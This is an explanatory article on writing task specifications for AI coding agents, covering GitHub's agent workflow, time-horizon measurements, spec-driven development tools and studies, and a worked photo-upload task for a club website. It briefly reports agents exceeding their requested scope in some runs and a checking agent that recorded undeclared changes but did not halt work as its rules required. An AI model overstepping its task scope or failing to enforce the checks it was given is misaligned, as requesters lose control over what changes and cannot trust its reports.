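# Task Specifications and Responsibility for Review When AI Agents Write Software

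## How software work is handed to an agent

A *coding agent* is an AI system that reads a codebase, edits files, runs commands and submits a finished change with little or no step-by-step direction. Older programming assistants suggest the next few lines while a programmer types. With an agent, the programmer describes a whole task, turns to other work and comes back to a proposed change. The *requester* is the person who hands over the task. The *task specification* is everything the requester states about what the change must do, must not do and must leave alone.

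People often claim that the quality of the task specification limits how well an agent does software work, and that an agent will complete a clear task but get a vague one wrong. Judging this claim requires knowing how a request becomes running software and where a person still looks at the work along the way.

### From issue to production

*Requirements, Tasks, and Specifications*, a lesson in an Aalto University course on software engineering with AI assistance, uses the example request "Make a tool that summarizes grades." Suppose a teacher wants such a tool, and the school's software team gives the job to Copilot cloud agent, GitHub's coding agent. The steps are much the same with other companies' agents, though the details differ.

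The team keeps its code in a *repository*, which holds the files and the history of every change to them. The team also keeps a list of *issues*, in which people report faults or ask for features. Each issue has a title, a description and a thread of comments. A team member writes up the teacher's request as an issue and picks Copilot from the list of possible assignees. According to GitHub, the requester can then add guidance, such as which coding patterns to follow, what to test and which files the agent should not modify. Limits on files are part of the task's *scope*, which is what the task includes, what it excludes and what the agent may touch.

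The agent receives the issue's title and description, any comments posted by then, and any added guidance. It does not see later comments on the issue. If the teacher remembers in the afternoon that some grades are letters and says so in a comment on the issue, the agent will still treat all grades as numbers. The teacher has to put the correction on the agent's proposed change instead. The agent also reads any custom instructions in the repository, which are short standing notes on how to build and test the project and on the team's conventions.

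The agent then starts work on a *branch*, a separate version of the code where edits affect nobody else. According to Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks*, the first visible signs are an eyes emoji on the issue and a draft *pull request* from the agent, a proposed change to the codebase submitted for review. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* explains that the agent has its own temporary computing environment, where it can explore the code, make changes and run *automated tests*. An automated test is a small program that runs a piece of the software on a known input and compares the result with the expected one. A test for the grade tool might supply the grades 40, 70 and 90 and check that the tool prints a count of 3 and a minimum of 40. Each session has a hard limit of 59 minutes, and each task can change only one repository and open exactly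 one pull request. GitHub advises requesters to break longer work into smaller tasks.

When the agent finishes, it asks the requester to review the change. The reviewer mostly reads the *diff*, a line-by-line display of what the change adds and removes. If the reviewer asks for corrections in a comment, the agent starts another session to make them. It responds only to people who have permission to change the repository.

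Most teams also use *continuous integration*, in which a server builds the project and runs its tests whenever someone proposes a change, to catch changes that break something elsewhere before they join the shared code. On GitHub these checks can have access to passwords and other secrets, so by default a person must look at the agent's proposed change and click a button before they run. A team can turn this requirement off. The agent may therefore report that its tests passed in its own environment before the project's shared checks have run.

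Someone then *merges* the pull request, which means accepting it into the shared codebase. The last step is *deployment*, when the new version is installed in *production*, the machines that real users rely on. Some teams deploy by hand, on a schedule. Others automatically deploy every merged change within minutes, so the merge is the last human decision before a change reaches users.

GitHub's *Code review in the age of AI* dates the company's pull request to 2008, long before coding agents, and describes it as a diff with a social workflow of comments and approvals around it. Teams built that workflow to review changes written by colleagues, and they now use it to review an agent's changes as well.

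### What agents can do in late 2026

Agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best-known measure of this ability is the *time horizon*, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the difficulty of the tasks an agent can complete, measured in human working time. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each of more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software. It then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so the time horizon does not show how long the agent itself works.

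In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks were too short to give reliable figures above 16 hours. In November it published results from a harder set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

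These figures are for METR's standard set of tasks, which it designed to be self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a computer can check. OpenAI limits its own claim in a similar way. In September 2026, its *Research acceleration* (2026) announced a system that can carry out "well-defined" research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

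Results on everyday work are weaker. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November, when agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running trained models). In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the group's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The investor Ramez Naam estimated the size of the difference from internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Faisal relays his estimate that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while extrapolation from METR's chart would give lengths 33 and 41 times greater.

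That gap is consistent with the claim about specifications but doesn't establish it, because everyday tasks also differ from METR's in other ways. They often involve large, old codebases, and it can be hard to tell whether the result is right even when everyone agrees on what was wanted.

### What changes when the worker is an agent

Suppose the teacher's request goes to a human programmer instead. The lesson from Aalto University lists the questions an engineer would still have to ask: where the grades come from, what counts as a valid grade, which summary to produce, how to handle errors and what to print. The teacher may not notice that the request leaves these questions open, because they have worked with the school's grading system for years. The programmer asks the teacher in the corridor. A programmer who has been at the school for a while may not need to ask, because they remember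 the complaints when last year's report counted absent pupils as scoring zero.

A two-line issue often works between colleagues because they already know most of the specification and the issue only has to refer to it. METR similarly notes that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge or familiarity with the code, so the tasks in its own measurements are closer to what a new hire or freelance contractor would face.

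An agent starts with the repository, the issue and any written instructions from the team. If these leave a question open, the agent may guess. Many guesses are sensible, but a wrong one may be hard to spot. For example, a tool that averages grades might be given four pupils, three with grades of 40, 70 and 90 and a fourth who was ill and has no grade. The average is about 67 if the tool skips the missing grade and 50 if it counts it as zero. Both versions run without an error, and a reviewer who does not know the school's rule has no reason to prefer either.

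A requester can close some of these gaps in advance by writing *acceptance criteria*, conditions a change must meet to be accepted, each of which a person or program can check as met or unmet. For the grade tool, one criterion the Aalto lesson suggests is that the tool must report invalid input when run with the values 40, "bad" and 90. But nobody can write a criterion about absent pupils until someone has thought of that case.

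The difference between an agent and a human colleague has narrowed. On some plans Copilot can store details about a repository for use in later tasks, and it keeps the context of earlier sessions on the same pull request. A requester can also ask for a plan before the agent writes any code, or steer it with further prompts while it works. Human workers can lack context too, since a contractor on their first day knows no more about last year's complaints than an agent does.

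The difference in consequences has not narrowed in the same way. A programmer who delivers a wrong average will hear about it from the teacher, and may remember it the next time a column has a blank in it. The programmer's name also stays on the work. Git, the program most teams use to track changes, has a "blame" command that shows who last changed each line. Jon Wiggins, a machine learning engineer quoted in GitHub's article on code review, says of agent-written code that "it's on me to clean it up" before his name appears in that record. The agent has no job or reputation to lose. Training can make it more careful, but when it guesses wrong, the consequences fall on the requester, whoever approved the change and the people who use the software.

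### An older argument about what is hard

Long before coding agents, Brooks (1986) argued in *No Silver Bullet* that the description is the difficult part of making software. Brooks divided the work into two kinds. The essential part is working out a program's concepts and how they fit together. The accidental part is expressing those concepts in a programming language and making them run on a real machine. This distinction limits how much any tool for the accidental part can help. If that part takes up a share *a* of all effort, a tool that removed it entirely would speed up the work by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*). The work would go twice as fast if *a* were one half, but a tenfold gain requires *a* to be at least nine tenths, and Brooks doubted that it was anywhere near so large. Brooks considered "deciding precisely what to build" the hardest single part of building a system, and mistakes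 in it the hardest to correct later. Even a perfect proof that a program is correct can only establish that it meets its specification.

Agents now do some of the design and testing of concepts that Brooks counted as essential work, so they have not simply made code easier to write and left the deciding to people. The limit on productivity gains may therefore be higher than his argument suggests. Brooks also thought that clients do not know what they want and cannot completely specify a modern system until they have built and tried some versions of it. He recommended making prototypes early and letting the software grow. People can cite Brooks in support of either writing a full specification before any code exists or sending the agent a rough request and looking at what comes back.

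### Where the limit might lie

The current debate includes three views of what limits work handed to an agent. The specify-first view is that the requester should settle the requirements in writing before the agent starts. Its most thorough form, *spec-driven development*, uses the written specification to guide or even generate the code. The short-instructions view is that a capable agent can work out most of what it needs from the code, so long instructions take more effort than they save, and the requester learns more from a quick first version. The review view is that agents already produce changes faster than people can check them, so better task descriptions don't remove the real constraint, which is review. *Accountability*, the duty to explain and justify a decision and to bear its consequences, is a separate question. When an agent's change turns out to be wrong, some person or organisation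 has to answer for it.

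## The case for writing the specification first

The argument for writing the specification first starts with the choices that a request leaves open. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) gives the example "Add photo sharing to my app." Someone has to decide which image formats the app will accept, how large a photo can be, where to store the photos and who can delete them. The requester may not have thought about any of this, but the finished program will have a rule for each, even if the rule is that photos can be any size.

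Piskala's better version of the request is only four sentences long. In it, users can upload JPEG or PNG photos of up to 10 MB. The app shrinks each photo to at most 1,024 pixels and stores it under the user's ID. Only the person who uploaded a photo can delete it.

An agent given a brief task description often doesn't ask about what was left out. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, call this "assumption injection", in which the model fills the gap itself and its guess immediately becomes working code. The finished change doesn't show which decisions were the requester's and which were the agent's. The app runs, and the agent's tests pass because the agent wrote them with the same assumptions. If the agent decided that anyone who can see a photo can also delete it, the feature will look complete until someone loses a photo. By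 then, other parts of the app may depend on that rule. The requester could have answered the question in ten seconds at the start, but now the team has to trace the fault, fix it, review the fix and explain the loss to the user.

Small chances of a wrong guess add up quickly. Suppose a request leaves ten choices open and the agent guesses each one correctly 90% of the time. The chance that all ten are right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With twenty open choices, it is about 12%. If the requester settles five of the ten in writing, the chance rises to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. To reach 90% with all ten still open, the agent would have to guess each one correctly about 99% of the time.

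This arithmetic assumes that the guesses are independent, and real ones often aren't. An agent that correctly assumes the app is a private family album will probably get several of the privacy choices right together, and an agent that assumes it is a public website will get several wrong together. This correlation raises the chance that all ten are right above 35%, though it can't exceed 90%. Better models guess better, but mainly where the code or common practice offers a clue. The repository is unlikely to show whether the family wants grandparents to be able to delete photos.

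### Paying now or later

Eisele similarly argues in *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Clear Specs* that a vague prompt lets work start at once but moves effort into later rework, where it is harder to see. Each round of correction uses more computing and pulls a person back into a task they had left. That person also has to judge every new version by eye, because nobody has written down what would count as right. Acceptance criteria take effort at the start, but once someone has turned them into automated tests, the tests check the same conditions on every run with almost no further effort.

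Eisele argues that lengthening a specification lowers total cost at first and then raises it. He places the lowest point of this U-shaped curve around well-structured acceptance criteria, well short of a 40-page requirements document. A small task may need only a goal, some examples, a few criteria and a note of what to leave out. Routine work such as moving data between systems justifies more detail because its results are easy to test, while exploratory work justifies less. Chains of agents need the most, since one agent's misreading becomes the next agent's starting point. Eisele gives no measurements for the curve, so its shape is a reasoned guess.

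The specification can also be wrong. It may contradict itself, omit what should happen when an outside service refuses a request, or match what the requester wrote but not what they meant. If an agent follows a faulty specification exactly, its code passes every check, which makes the fault hard to trace. Eisele therefore counts checking the specification as separate work, and suggests having one agent write a draft and another look for faults in the draft before a person approves it.

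Leonardo Stern, an engineer at the travel-booking company Agoda, reached a similar position by asking why faster coding has done so little to speed up whole projects. According to InfoQ's *AI Coding Assistants Haven’t Sped up Delivery*, Stern argues that coding was never the bottleneck, drawing on Brooks's argument about how little a project gains from speeding up only one part of the work. He says the limit now lies in specification and verification, which both need human judgement. Stern wants engineers to write specifications precise enough for an agent to carry out, and then to judge the result by evidence without inspecting every line. He also thinks the reason for keeping teams small is now that five people can agree on intent and awkward cases in a way that fifteen usually can't. Marc Brooker of Amazon Web Services, which sells a tool for writing specifications, makes much the same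 argument about bottlenecks in SE Radio's *Marc Brooker on Spec-Driven AI Dev* (2026).

InfoQ compares Stern's account with data that the analytics company Faros AI collected from more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily completed 21% more tasks and merged 98% more pull requests, but the time spent reviewing pull requests rose by 91%. These figures support Stern's point about verification but not his point about specification, because they don't measure how well the teams described their tasks. They fit the view that emphasizes review at least as well as they fit his.

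### Spec-driven development

Spec-driven development turns this advice into a routine. The agent usually drafts the specification in conversation with the requester. The requester corrects the draft, and the agent then builds from the agreed text. The practice is very new. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub repositories, 92% of them added in 2026.

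The term covers several different practices. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes three degrees, according to what happens to the specification once the code exists:

- *Spec-first*: the team writes a specification for the task at hand and afterwards drops it.
- *Spec-anchored*: the team keeps the specification alongside the code and goes on using it when the feature changes.
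- *Spec-as-source*: people edit only the specification, and a tool regenerates the code from it.

Suppose the school with the grade tool decides a year later that absent pupils should count as zero. A spec-first team changes the code, and if it kept the old specification, that specification is now wrong. A spec-anchored team changes both the code and the specification. A spec-as-source team changes one sentence in the specification, and the coding tool produces new code.

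Some engineers already work in the last way without language models. In Piskala's example, car industry engineers design control systems in Simulink, a modelling program, and generate code that nobody edits by hand. But a language model is unpredictable, unlike a conventional code generator. When Böckeler generated code several times from one specification, the results differed, and making them more repeatable required making the specification more and more specific.

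Keeping a specification also has a drawback. O'Reilly's *The Right Amount of Spec for Agentic Development* recommends deleting most of the design text once code and tests exist, and keeping only what code expresses badly, such as business reasons and safety limits. Otherwise the project has two specifications, and agents may try to follow both.

The three tools Böckeler tried differ mainly in how much they have a team write and how long the text is meant to last. GitHub's Spec Kit is a free toolkit that works with many coding agents. The team first writes a "constitution", a set of principles for every change. For each new piece of work, the toolkit's commands then produce a specification, a technical plan and a task list, with checklists along the way. In Böckeler's trial, one specification came to eight files.

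Amazon's code editor, Kiro, uses a lighter process with three documents. The first is a requirements document, which contains short user stories with acceptance criteria in the form "given, when, then". The grade tool's criterion about invalid input would read "given the values 40, 'bad' and 90, when the teacher runs the tool, then it reports invalid input". The second is a design document, and the third is a list of tasks that refer to the numbered requirements.

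Tessl comes closest to spec-as-source. Böckeler tried a version that was still in private testing in October 2025. Each specification corresponded to one code file, which had a comment at the top warning people not to edit it.

GitHub describes Spec Kit's specifications as living documents that evolve with the project, yet the tool starts a new one for each change request. Agarwal and colleagues, who read the tools' documentation in 2026, report that Spec Kit lets the team decide whether to keep a specification up to date, and that GitHub documented this choice only in June. Kiro keeps one specification per feature and updates it as requirements change, a practice Böckeler had found no mention of a year earlier.

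None of these documents forces an agent to comply. *From Prompt to Process* (2026), a comparison of six such frameworks, identifies dependence on the agent's reading of the documents as Spec Kit's biggest weakness. Böckeler watched an agent mistake notes about existing code for instructions and write the same code again.

### Evidence that explicit requirements help

Onagh and Nayebi ran the most direct test of the silent-guess argument. They gave each of 72 people trained in requirements one of two short Python tasks, such as writing a function that suggests free meeting times in a calendar. All used the free version of ChatGPT. A third started immediately. Another third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest first filled in a longer template that also asked for rules that must always hold, things the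 program must not do, unusual cases and ways to choose between equally valid results. The researchers then ran 33 *hidden tests* on each program, automated checks that neither the participants nor the model could see while working.

Programs written without a specification failed an average of 21.5 of the 33 tests, compared with 19.7 for those written with the short template and 11.4 for those written with the long one. The largest improvement was on rules that must always hold, where the failure rate fell from 93% to 31%. Even so, only one of the 72 programs passed every test. People who had written no specification overestimated their programs' scores by about 23 percentage points, while those who used the long template underestimated theirs by about 22.

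All three groups started from the same description, and the researchers told none of them the hidden rules. The long template helped because it made people work out what the rules might be. A requester who knows the rules could gain more than these participants did.

The result warrants caution. The model was GPT-4o, which is far behind current agents, and the tasks took less than an hour. The headings in the long template also closely match the kinds of failure the tests checked for. The simple comparison between groups was highly significant, but in an adjusted analysis the difference between the long template and no specification lost significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

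Specifications that contained acceptance criteria had lower odds of passing the tests. Onagh and Nayebi suspect that people write more criteria for harder specifications. A simpler explanation may be that the short template has a heading for acceptance criteria and the long one doesn't, so the finding may only reflect which template people used.

InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* describes a smaller study in which models wrote their own specifications. The task was to build a banking service that upheld twenty rules. A weak model had a pass rate of 23.8% when asked for code directly, and the same rate when asked for a specification and code in a single reply. When it wrote the specification first and built from it in a separate step, the rate rose to 45%. With a sample of four, that gap could be chance (p ≈ 0.18), and the two-step version also gave the model a second pass at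 the problem. A strong model gained only about two points, since it already did the task well.

The same author ran an extra comparison on easier tasks. Asking strong models to think about unusual cases before coding raised the pass rate from 59% to 95%, and asking them for a specification first raised it to 92%. Most of the benefit on those tasks therefore seems to come from thinking before coding, whether or not the model writes a specification. But a model writing its own specification can't include facts that only the requester knows, and the case for writing the specification first is mostly about those facts.

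More precise wording doesn't always help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) identifies 69 programming tasks on which several models did better after the researchers altered the prompt.

There is clearer evidence for stating a task's scope. Abdo and Brom (2026), in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, cite a pilot by Qu and colleagues that used 76 pairs of harmless tasks. The agent was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the Chinese model GLM-4.6. When the prompt ended with a short list of what the agent could do and what lay outside the task, the agent never went beyond the request. When the researchers removed the list and changed nothing else, it went beyond the request in 17.1% of runs. The pilot tested only one agent with one model, but it isolated the effect of the list, which takes the requester only a few lines to write.

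### Evidence for the full method

A requester can write down rules and limits without adopting a toolkit, so these experiments don't show that spec-driven development works as a method. The evidence for that is much weaker, and Agarwal and colleagues note that it comes largely from the tools' vendors. Microsoft's *Spec-Driven Development* (2026) recommends the method as a way to keep a product true to its original intent, and Microsoft owns GitHub, which makes Spec Kit. The consultancy EY promises delivery times up to 50% shorter and 40% fewer defects in *Will AI Specification-Driven Development Redefine Software Design?* Such figures are weak evidence without a comparison group.

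Researchers who build such tools have published more careful tests, but most compare one version of a tool with another. Taghavi and Bhavani (2026), in *Spec Kit Agents*, added steps that make the agent check the repository at each stage. Over 128 runs, these checks raised a language model's rating of the work by 0.15 on a five-point scale. *CodeSpec* (2026) presents an agent that works from executable specifications. On 30 feature-writing tasks, it passed 70.7% of tests, against 65.3% for the next best agent running the same model. On a set of 100 tasks, however, it fully solved 17, while a deliberately minimal agent solved 24.

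Abdo and Brom studied their own method, in which a person approves each document before the next stage begins and each task lists the files the agent may change. In nine pieces of work across seven projects, ranging from a Fortran program to books, the agents doing the tasks made only one undeclared change in the project folder. The checking agent was less reliable. It recorded undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks but stopped work in only four of those, although the rules required it to stop every time. The study had no control group, so it can't show whether the work would have gone worse without the documents.

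The case reports are more mixed than the marketing. *Spec-Driven Development with AI*, from OrangeLoops, a firm that sells development services, describes building a mobile app with Spec Kit and Claude Code. Generating the code took about two hours, though some of the timing data was lost. Testing, repairs and review took four days. The team had left the visual designs out of the specification, and adding them afterwards took about four hours because the agent copied the layout but not the fonts, colours and spacing. The whole project took under two weeks. OrangeLoops estimated internally that two developers would otherwise have needed about six weeks.

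Thoughtworks (2026), the consultancy where Böckeler works, reports that much of the rework in existing systems comes from unclear intent, hidden assumptions and constraints that teams discover late. One of its teams found problems earlier after adopting a fixed sequence from specification to review. Its teams also complained that the code contained needless defensive checks and that the documents were long and tiring to read.

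Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had built such tools themselves. Most said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the improvement in models over the same period. Agents still departed from the specifications. One team, whose account the researchers found on Reddit, reported that the method used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text by which providers charge) as direct prompting and took about twice as long. After months of use, the team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code."

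Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of a specification may come from the developer having to work out the goal before handing over the task, and less from the agent reading it. They propose testing this by giving an agent the same tasks with a specification, without one, and after the developer has written one that the agent never sees.

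## How a task is prepared before an agent gets it

*Refinement*, or grooming, means turning a rough request into a task that is ready to start. Software teams did this long before coding agents existed, usually in a regular meeting where they went through the *backlog*, the list of tasks not yet started. Spec-driven development tools turn parts of refinement into fixed documents, but a requester can do all of it in the description field of an ordinary issue.

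Suppose a walking club has a website where members write reports of their walks. The committee asks the volunteer who runs the site to "let users upload photos", and the volunteer plans to give the job to a coding agent.

### The outcome and the reason for it

The volunteer starts by asking what the photos are for. Members email them to the club secretary, who spends Sunday evenings adding them to the reports. The committee wants members to add photos to their own reports without going through the secretary.

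Knowing the reason for a task helps with later choices. The photos will only appear on a web page, so the site can shrink them to 1,024 pixels on the longer side to save space. If the committee had wanted to print a calendar, the same rule would have made the photos too small, since 1,024 pixels cover less than nine centimetres at the usual print quality of 300 pixels per inch.

SE-ML's *Specification-Driven Development*, a guide to working with coding agents, recommends stating what must be true when the work is complete and leaving the steps to the agent. Its example of a weak request describes a login button in the page header that calls the login service, shows a spinner and handles errors. The better version opens with the goal that users can start logging in from any page. An agent given only the weak version could build the button exactly as described and still leave users unable to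 log in from pages without a header. The better version still specifies some of the method where the team has a reason to, such as using the existing button component and leaving the header's layout unchanged.

### Finding the open choices

The volunteer then lists what the request leaves open. File types, the size limit and who can delete a photo come to mind quickly. Others turn up only when the volunteer imagines using the feature. If a file is too large, does the member see an explanation? Does the site keep the original after shrinking it? Does 10 MB mean 10,000,000 bytes or 10,485,760 (10 × 1,024 × 1,024)? Programmers use both, so whether a file of 10,200,000 bytes is over the limit depends on which is meant.

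This list could go on for pages, so the volunteer needs a way to decide when to stop. Piskala suggests adding detail wherever a developer or an AI could read a requirement in more than one way, and leaving it alone where only one reading is reasonable. For example, the volunteer doesn't need to specify that photos should appear the right way up.

AI is useful for critiquing the draft. SE-ML suggests asking a model what is ambiguous, which unusual cases are missing, and "What could go wrong if an agent implements this literally?" Aalto University's example prompt asks the model to restate the task and give the required behaviour and acceptance criteria, then tells it not to write code. Otherwise the model may start building before anyone has answered its questions. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to its coding agent Codex, recommends having the agent interview the requester and challenge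 their assumptions. Anthropic's *Best practices* gives similar advice for larger features, and suggests starting a fresh session once the specification is complete so that the interview doesn't clutter the agent's context.

The training company Mountain Goat Software offers a free critic that people can add to ChatGPT or Claude. In the company's *How the Story Critic AI Skill Helps Teams Write Better Backlog Items*, the trainer Mike Cohn shows its response to a *user story*, a short request written from the user's side, about text chat in video meetings. The critic rated the story as needing significant refinement because it bundled several features together, even though it had a long list of acceptance criteria. The response included a suggestion to start with messages to everyone and add private messages later. It also included questions about whether guests could use the chat and what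 "near real time" would mean in a test. Cohn warns teams not to treat the critic's output as a verdict.

For the club, a model might usefully point out that many phones record the location inside each photo, but it can't decide what to do about that. Walkers may like to see where on the route someone took a picture. But a photo that a member took in their kitchen before setting off would give away their home address. The committee knows its members and will have to deal with any complaint, so it decides that the site should remove the location.

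The committee also has to decide whether to keep the rule that only the uploader can delete a photo, because it stops the committee from removing an unsuitable picture. A model would probably suggest letting administrators delete photos too, as many websites do. This committee has argued about who edits whose reports, so it prefers to ask the uploader first and have the volunteer step in if that fails. Another club could reasonably give administrators the power instead.

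A model that drafts the whole task may settle such questions without anyone noticing. If its draft includes a limit of 20 photos per report, the number will look as official as the rules the committee chose. The AI section of adorsys-gis' *Refinement meeting checklist* therefore covers whether AI drafted or changed the text, who reviewed it, which sources they checked and what assumptions remain.

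### Scope and size

The club's site already lets members attach a route map as a PDF. An agent adding photo uploads will probably reuse that code, which is sensible. It may also rewrite the code so that one function handles both kinds of file, and apply the 10 MB limit to maps as well. The request "let users upload photos" doesn't rule this out. The volunteer therefore writes that route-map uploads must keep working as they do now and that the agent must not edit the route-map code. The adorsys-gis checklist has separate questions about what the team should not *refactor* (restructure without changing what it does) and what it should not redesign. In the pilot by Qu and colleagues, a short list of this kind kept the agent within the request.

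Existing behaviour is harder to protect if nobody is sure what it is. The volunteer may not know, for instance, whether the site limits the size of maps. For old systems, SE-ML recommends writing one specification of what the software does now and another of what it should do afterwards. Any difference between them is the change the requester wants, and everything else should stay the same.

Then the volunteer checks the size of the job. The committee has also mentioned albums, captions and a photo competition, and an agent could attempt all of them at once. The result might be too large for one person to review properly, and a fault in the competition feature would delay the uploads. Atlassian's *Spec driven development with Rovo Dev* limits each step of a plan to one reasonably sized pull request.

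Each piece should also be useful on its own. If the volunteer split the job into database changes, server code and web page, the first two pull requests would contain nothing a reviewer could try out. Albums, captions and the competition can each be left for a separate issue. Uploading and deleting stay in one issue because a member who posts the wrong photo will want to remove it the same day.

### Writing criteria that someone can check

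In *Creating better acceptance criteria for user stories* (2015), a UK government technology team lists what it keeps out of its acceptance criteria, including technical details, general development practices and the solution itself. It recommends choosing a solution as late as possible. But GitHub advises people to tell its agent which files to change, though it says the agent can often find the right code without being told. The volunteer can follow both recommendations by putting the location of the upload code under a heading for context. The acceptance criteria then describe only what the finished site does, and still hold if the agent finds a better place for the code.

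*Given-When-Then* is a common form for a criterion. Daniel Terhorst-North and Chris Matts developed it as part of behaviour-driven development, a method that describes software through examples of its behaviour, according to Fowler (2013), in *Given When Then*. "Given" introduces the situation beforehand, "when" the action, and "then" the result that someone should be able to observe. Agile Alliance gives the example of a customer whose account is in credit and who tries to withdraw less than the card's limit, in which case the withdrawal should go through without errors. For the club, one criterion is:

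> Given a photo that Asha uploaded, when Ben signs in and tries to delete it, then the site refuses and the photo stays.

Programs such as Cucumber can run sentences like this as automated tests once a programmer has connected each phrase to code. The form helps even without such a program, because it makes the writer state the starting situation. The criterion "deletion works correctly" leaves out who is deleting whose photo.

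EARS, a sentence format for requirements, suits general rules better than single examples. Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues introduced it in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)* in 2009 at Rolls-Royce, where they worked on engine control systems. Every EARS requirement contains "the [system] shall [response]". The writer can put conditions and a triggering event before this, and the opening word shows which of five types the requirement is.

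| Type | Opening | Example for a club website |
|---|---|---|
| Always true | The | The site shall store each photo with its longer side at 1,024 pixels or less. |
| Event | When | When a member deletes their own photo, the site shall remove it from the report. |
| Unwanted event | If … then | If a member uploads a file over 10,000,000 bytes, then the site shall reject it and state the limit. |
| State | While | While a visitor is signed out, the site shall refuse uploads. |
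| Optional feature | Where | Where the site includes public pages, the site shall leave members' names off the photos there. |

Unwanted events have their own pattern because, in the authors' experience, early requirements often omit them, which leads to costly rework. The conditions also matter, as in a pair of their examples where the control system must allow reverse thrust if the pilot commands it on the ground and block it if the pilot commands it in flight.

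Mavin and colleagues tested the patterns by rewriting a section of the certification rules for aircraft engines. They looked for eight common problems, including ambiguity, missing requirements and untestable statements, and the rewritten version had no instances of five of them. The trial was small, and the team developed the patterns while rewriting that same text, so a good fit was likely. A requirement can also follow the patterns and still leave out a decision. "If a file is too large, then the site shall respond appropriately" fits the grammar, but the agent has to guess what the site should do.

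The volunteer needs both general rules and specific examples. A rule covers every file but doesn't specify which ones to test. Code can pass a single example by luck, especially when the rule sets a limit. If the test files were 3 MB and 50 MB, code with a limit of 5, 10 or 40 MB would pass both tests. If one file is exactly 10,000,000 bytes and the other is a byte larger, only code with the right limit passes both. These two files also catch the common mistake of accepting only files under 10 MB when the rule allows files up to 10 MB.

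Each criterion then needs a named check, preferably a command that the agent can run. Anthropic's guide explains that without a check, the agent stops when the work looks done, and the person has to find every mistake. If the check is a command that passes or fails, the agent can run it, read the result and try again. Defining when the work is done matters even more in Codex's Goal mode, which is for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Prompting*, the agent uses the text of the goal both as its instructions and to judge whether it has finished. Given the goal "let users upload photos", it could reasonably stop after one photo had uploaded.

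Ideally, the tests are written before the code. Anthropic's *Give Claude a feedback loop* recommends this for fixing bugs. The agent first writes a failing test that reproduces the bug, the requester saves it, and the agent then has to make the test pass without editing it. The same order works for a new feature, provided a person reads the tests before the agent starts on the code.

### The finished task

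SE-ML's template has five parts: goal, constraints, context, acceptance criteria and what is out of scope. OpenAI's has four similar parts, with the acceptance criteria labeled "done when". The volunteer adds a part on when to stop and ask. Readers of addyo, engineer Addy Osmani's newsletter, single out its three levels of boundary for agents: what to always do, what to ask about first and what to never do. The middle level is useful for changes that might be right but that the requester would want to know about. Asking too often would stop the agent every few minutes, so the volunteer limits this level to changes that would be awkward to undo.

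The finished issue reads:

> *Goal.* Members can add photos to their own walk reports without going through the secretary.
>
> *Context.* The code for uploading route maps is in `uploads/maps.py`. The site already has Pillow, a library that can resize images.
>
> *Rules.*
> - Signed-in members can upload JPEG or PNG files only. Check the file's contents, not its name.
> - Each file can be at most 10 MB (10,000,000 bytes) before resizing.
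> - Shrink each photo so that its longer side is at most 1,024 pixels. Keep its proportions and never enlarge it. Remove location data and do not keep the original.
> - Only the member who uploaded a photo can delete it. Committee members have no special rights.
>
> *Out of scope.* Do not change route-map uploads or the sign-in code. Do not add albums, captions or comments.
>
> *Ask first.* Stop and leave a question on the pull request before adding a library or changing an existing database table, or if two of these rules conflict.
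>
> *Acceptance criteria.*
> 1. A JPEG of exactly 10,000,000 bytes uploads successfully.
> 2. The site rejects a JPEG of 10,000,001 bytes, shows the limit and stores nothing.
> 3. The site rejects a PDF renamed `hill.jpg`.
> 4. A JPEG and a PNG of 4,032 × 3,024 pixels each come out at 1,024 × 768 with no location data. A photo of 800 × 600 keeps its size.
> 5. Given a photo that Asha uploaded, when Ben signs in and sends a delete request straight to the server, then the server refuses and the photo stays.
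> 6. When Asha deletes the photo, it disappears from the report and from storage.
> 7. Route maps upload exactly as before.
> 8. The secretary can add a photo from a phone without help.
>
> *Checks.* `pytest tests/test_photos.py` covers criteria 1 to 6, and `pytest tests/test_maps.py` covers criterion 7. The volunteer will try criterion 8 with the secretary before merging.

An agent that received only "let users upload photos" could have built a site that stores every photo at full size. The volunteer would have tested it with one photo and seen it work. A month later someone would add thirty 5 MB phone photos to a report, and anyone opening that page would have to download 150 MB, which criterion 4 rules out.

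The original wording also allows a subtler fault. The site could show the delete button only beside a member's own photos, while the server checks only that the person asking has signed in. A tester who clicks through the site won't find the problem, but any signed-in member who knows how to send a request without the button can delete every photo in the club's reports. Criterion 5 therefore has Ben send his request straight to the server, a detail that the shorter version of the criterion left out.

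The issue is many times longer than the request, but it still leaves the agent plenty to decide, such as where the button goes and how the server stores the files. Code that passes all eight criteria may still not be good enough to merge.
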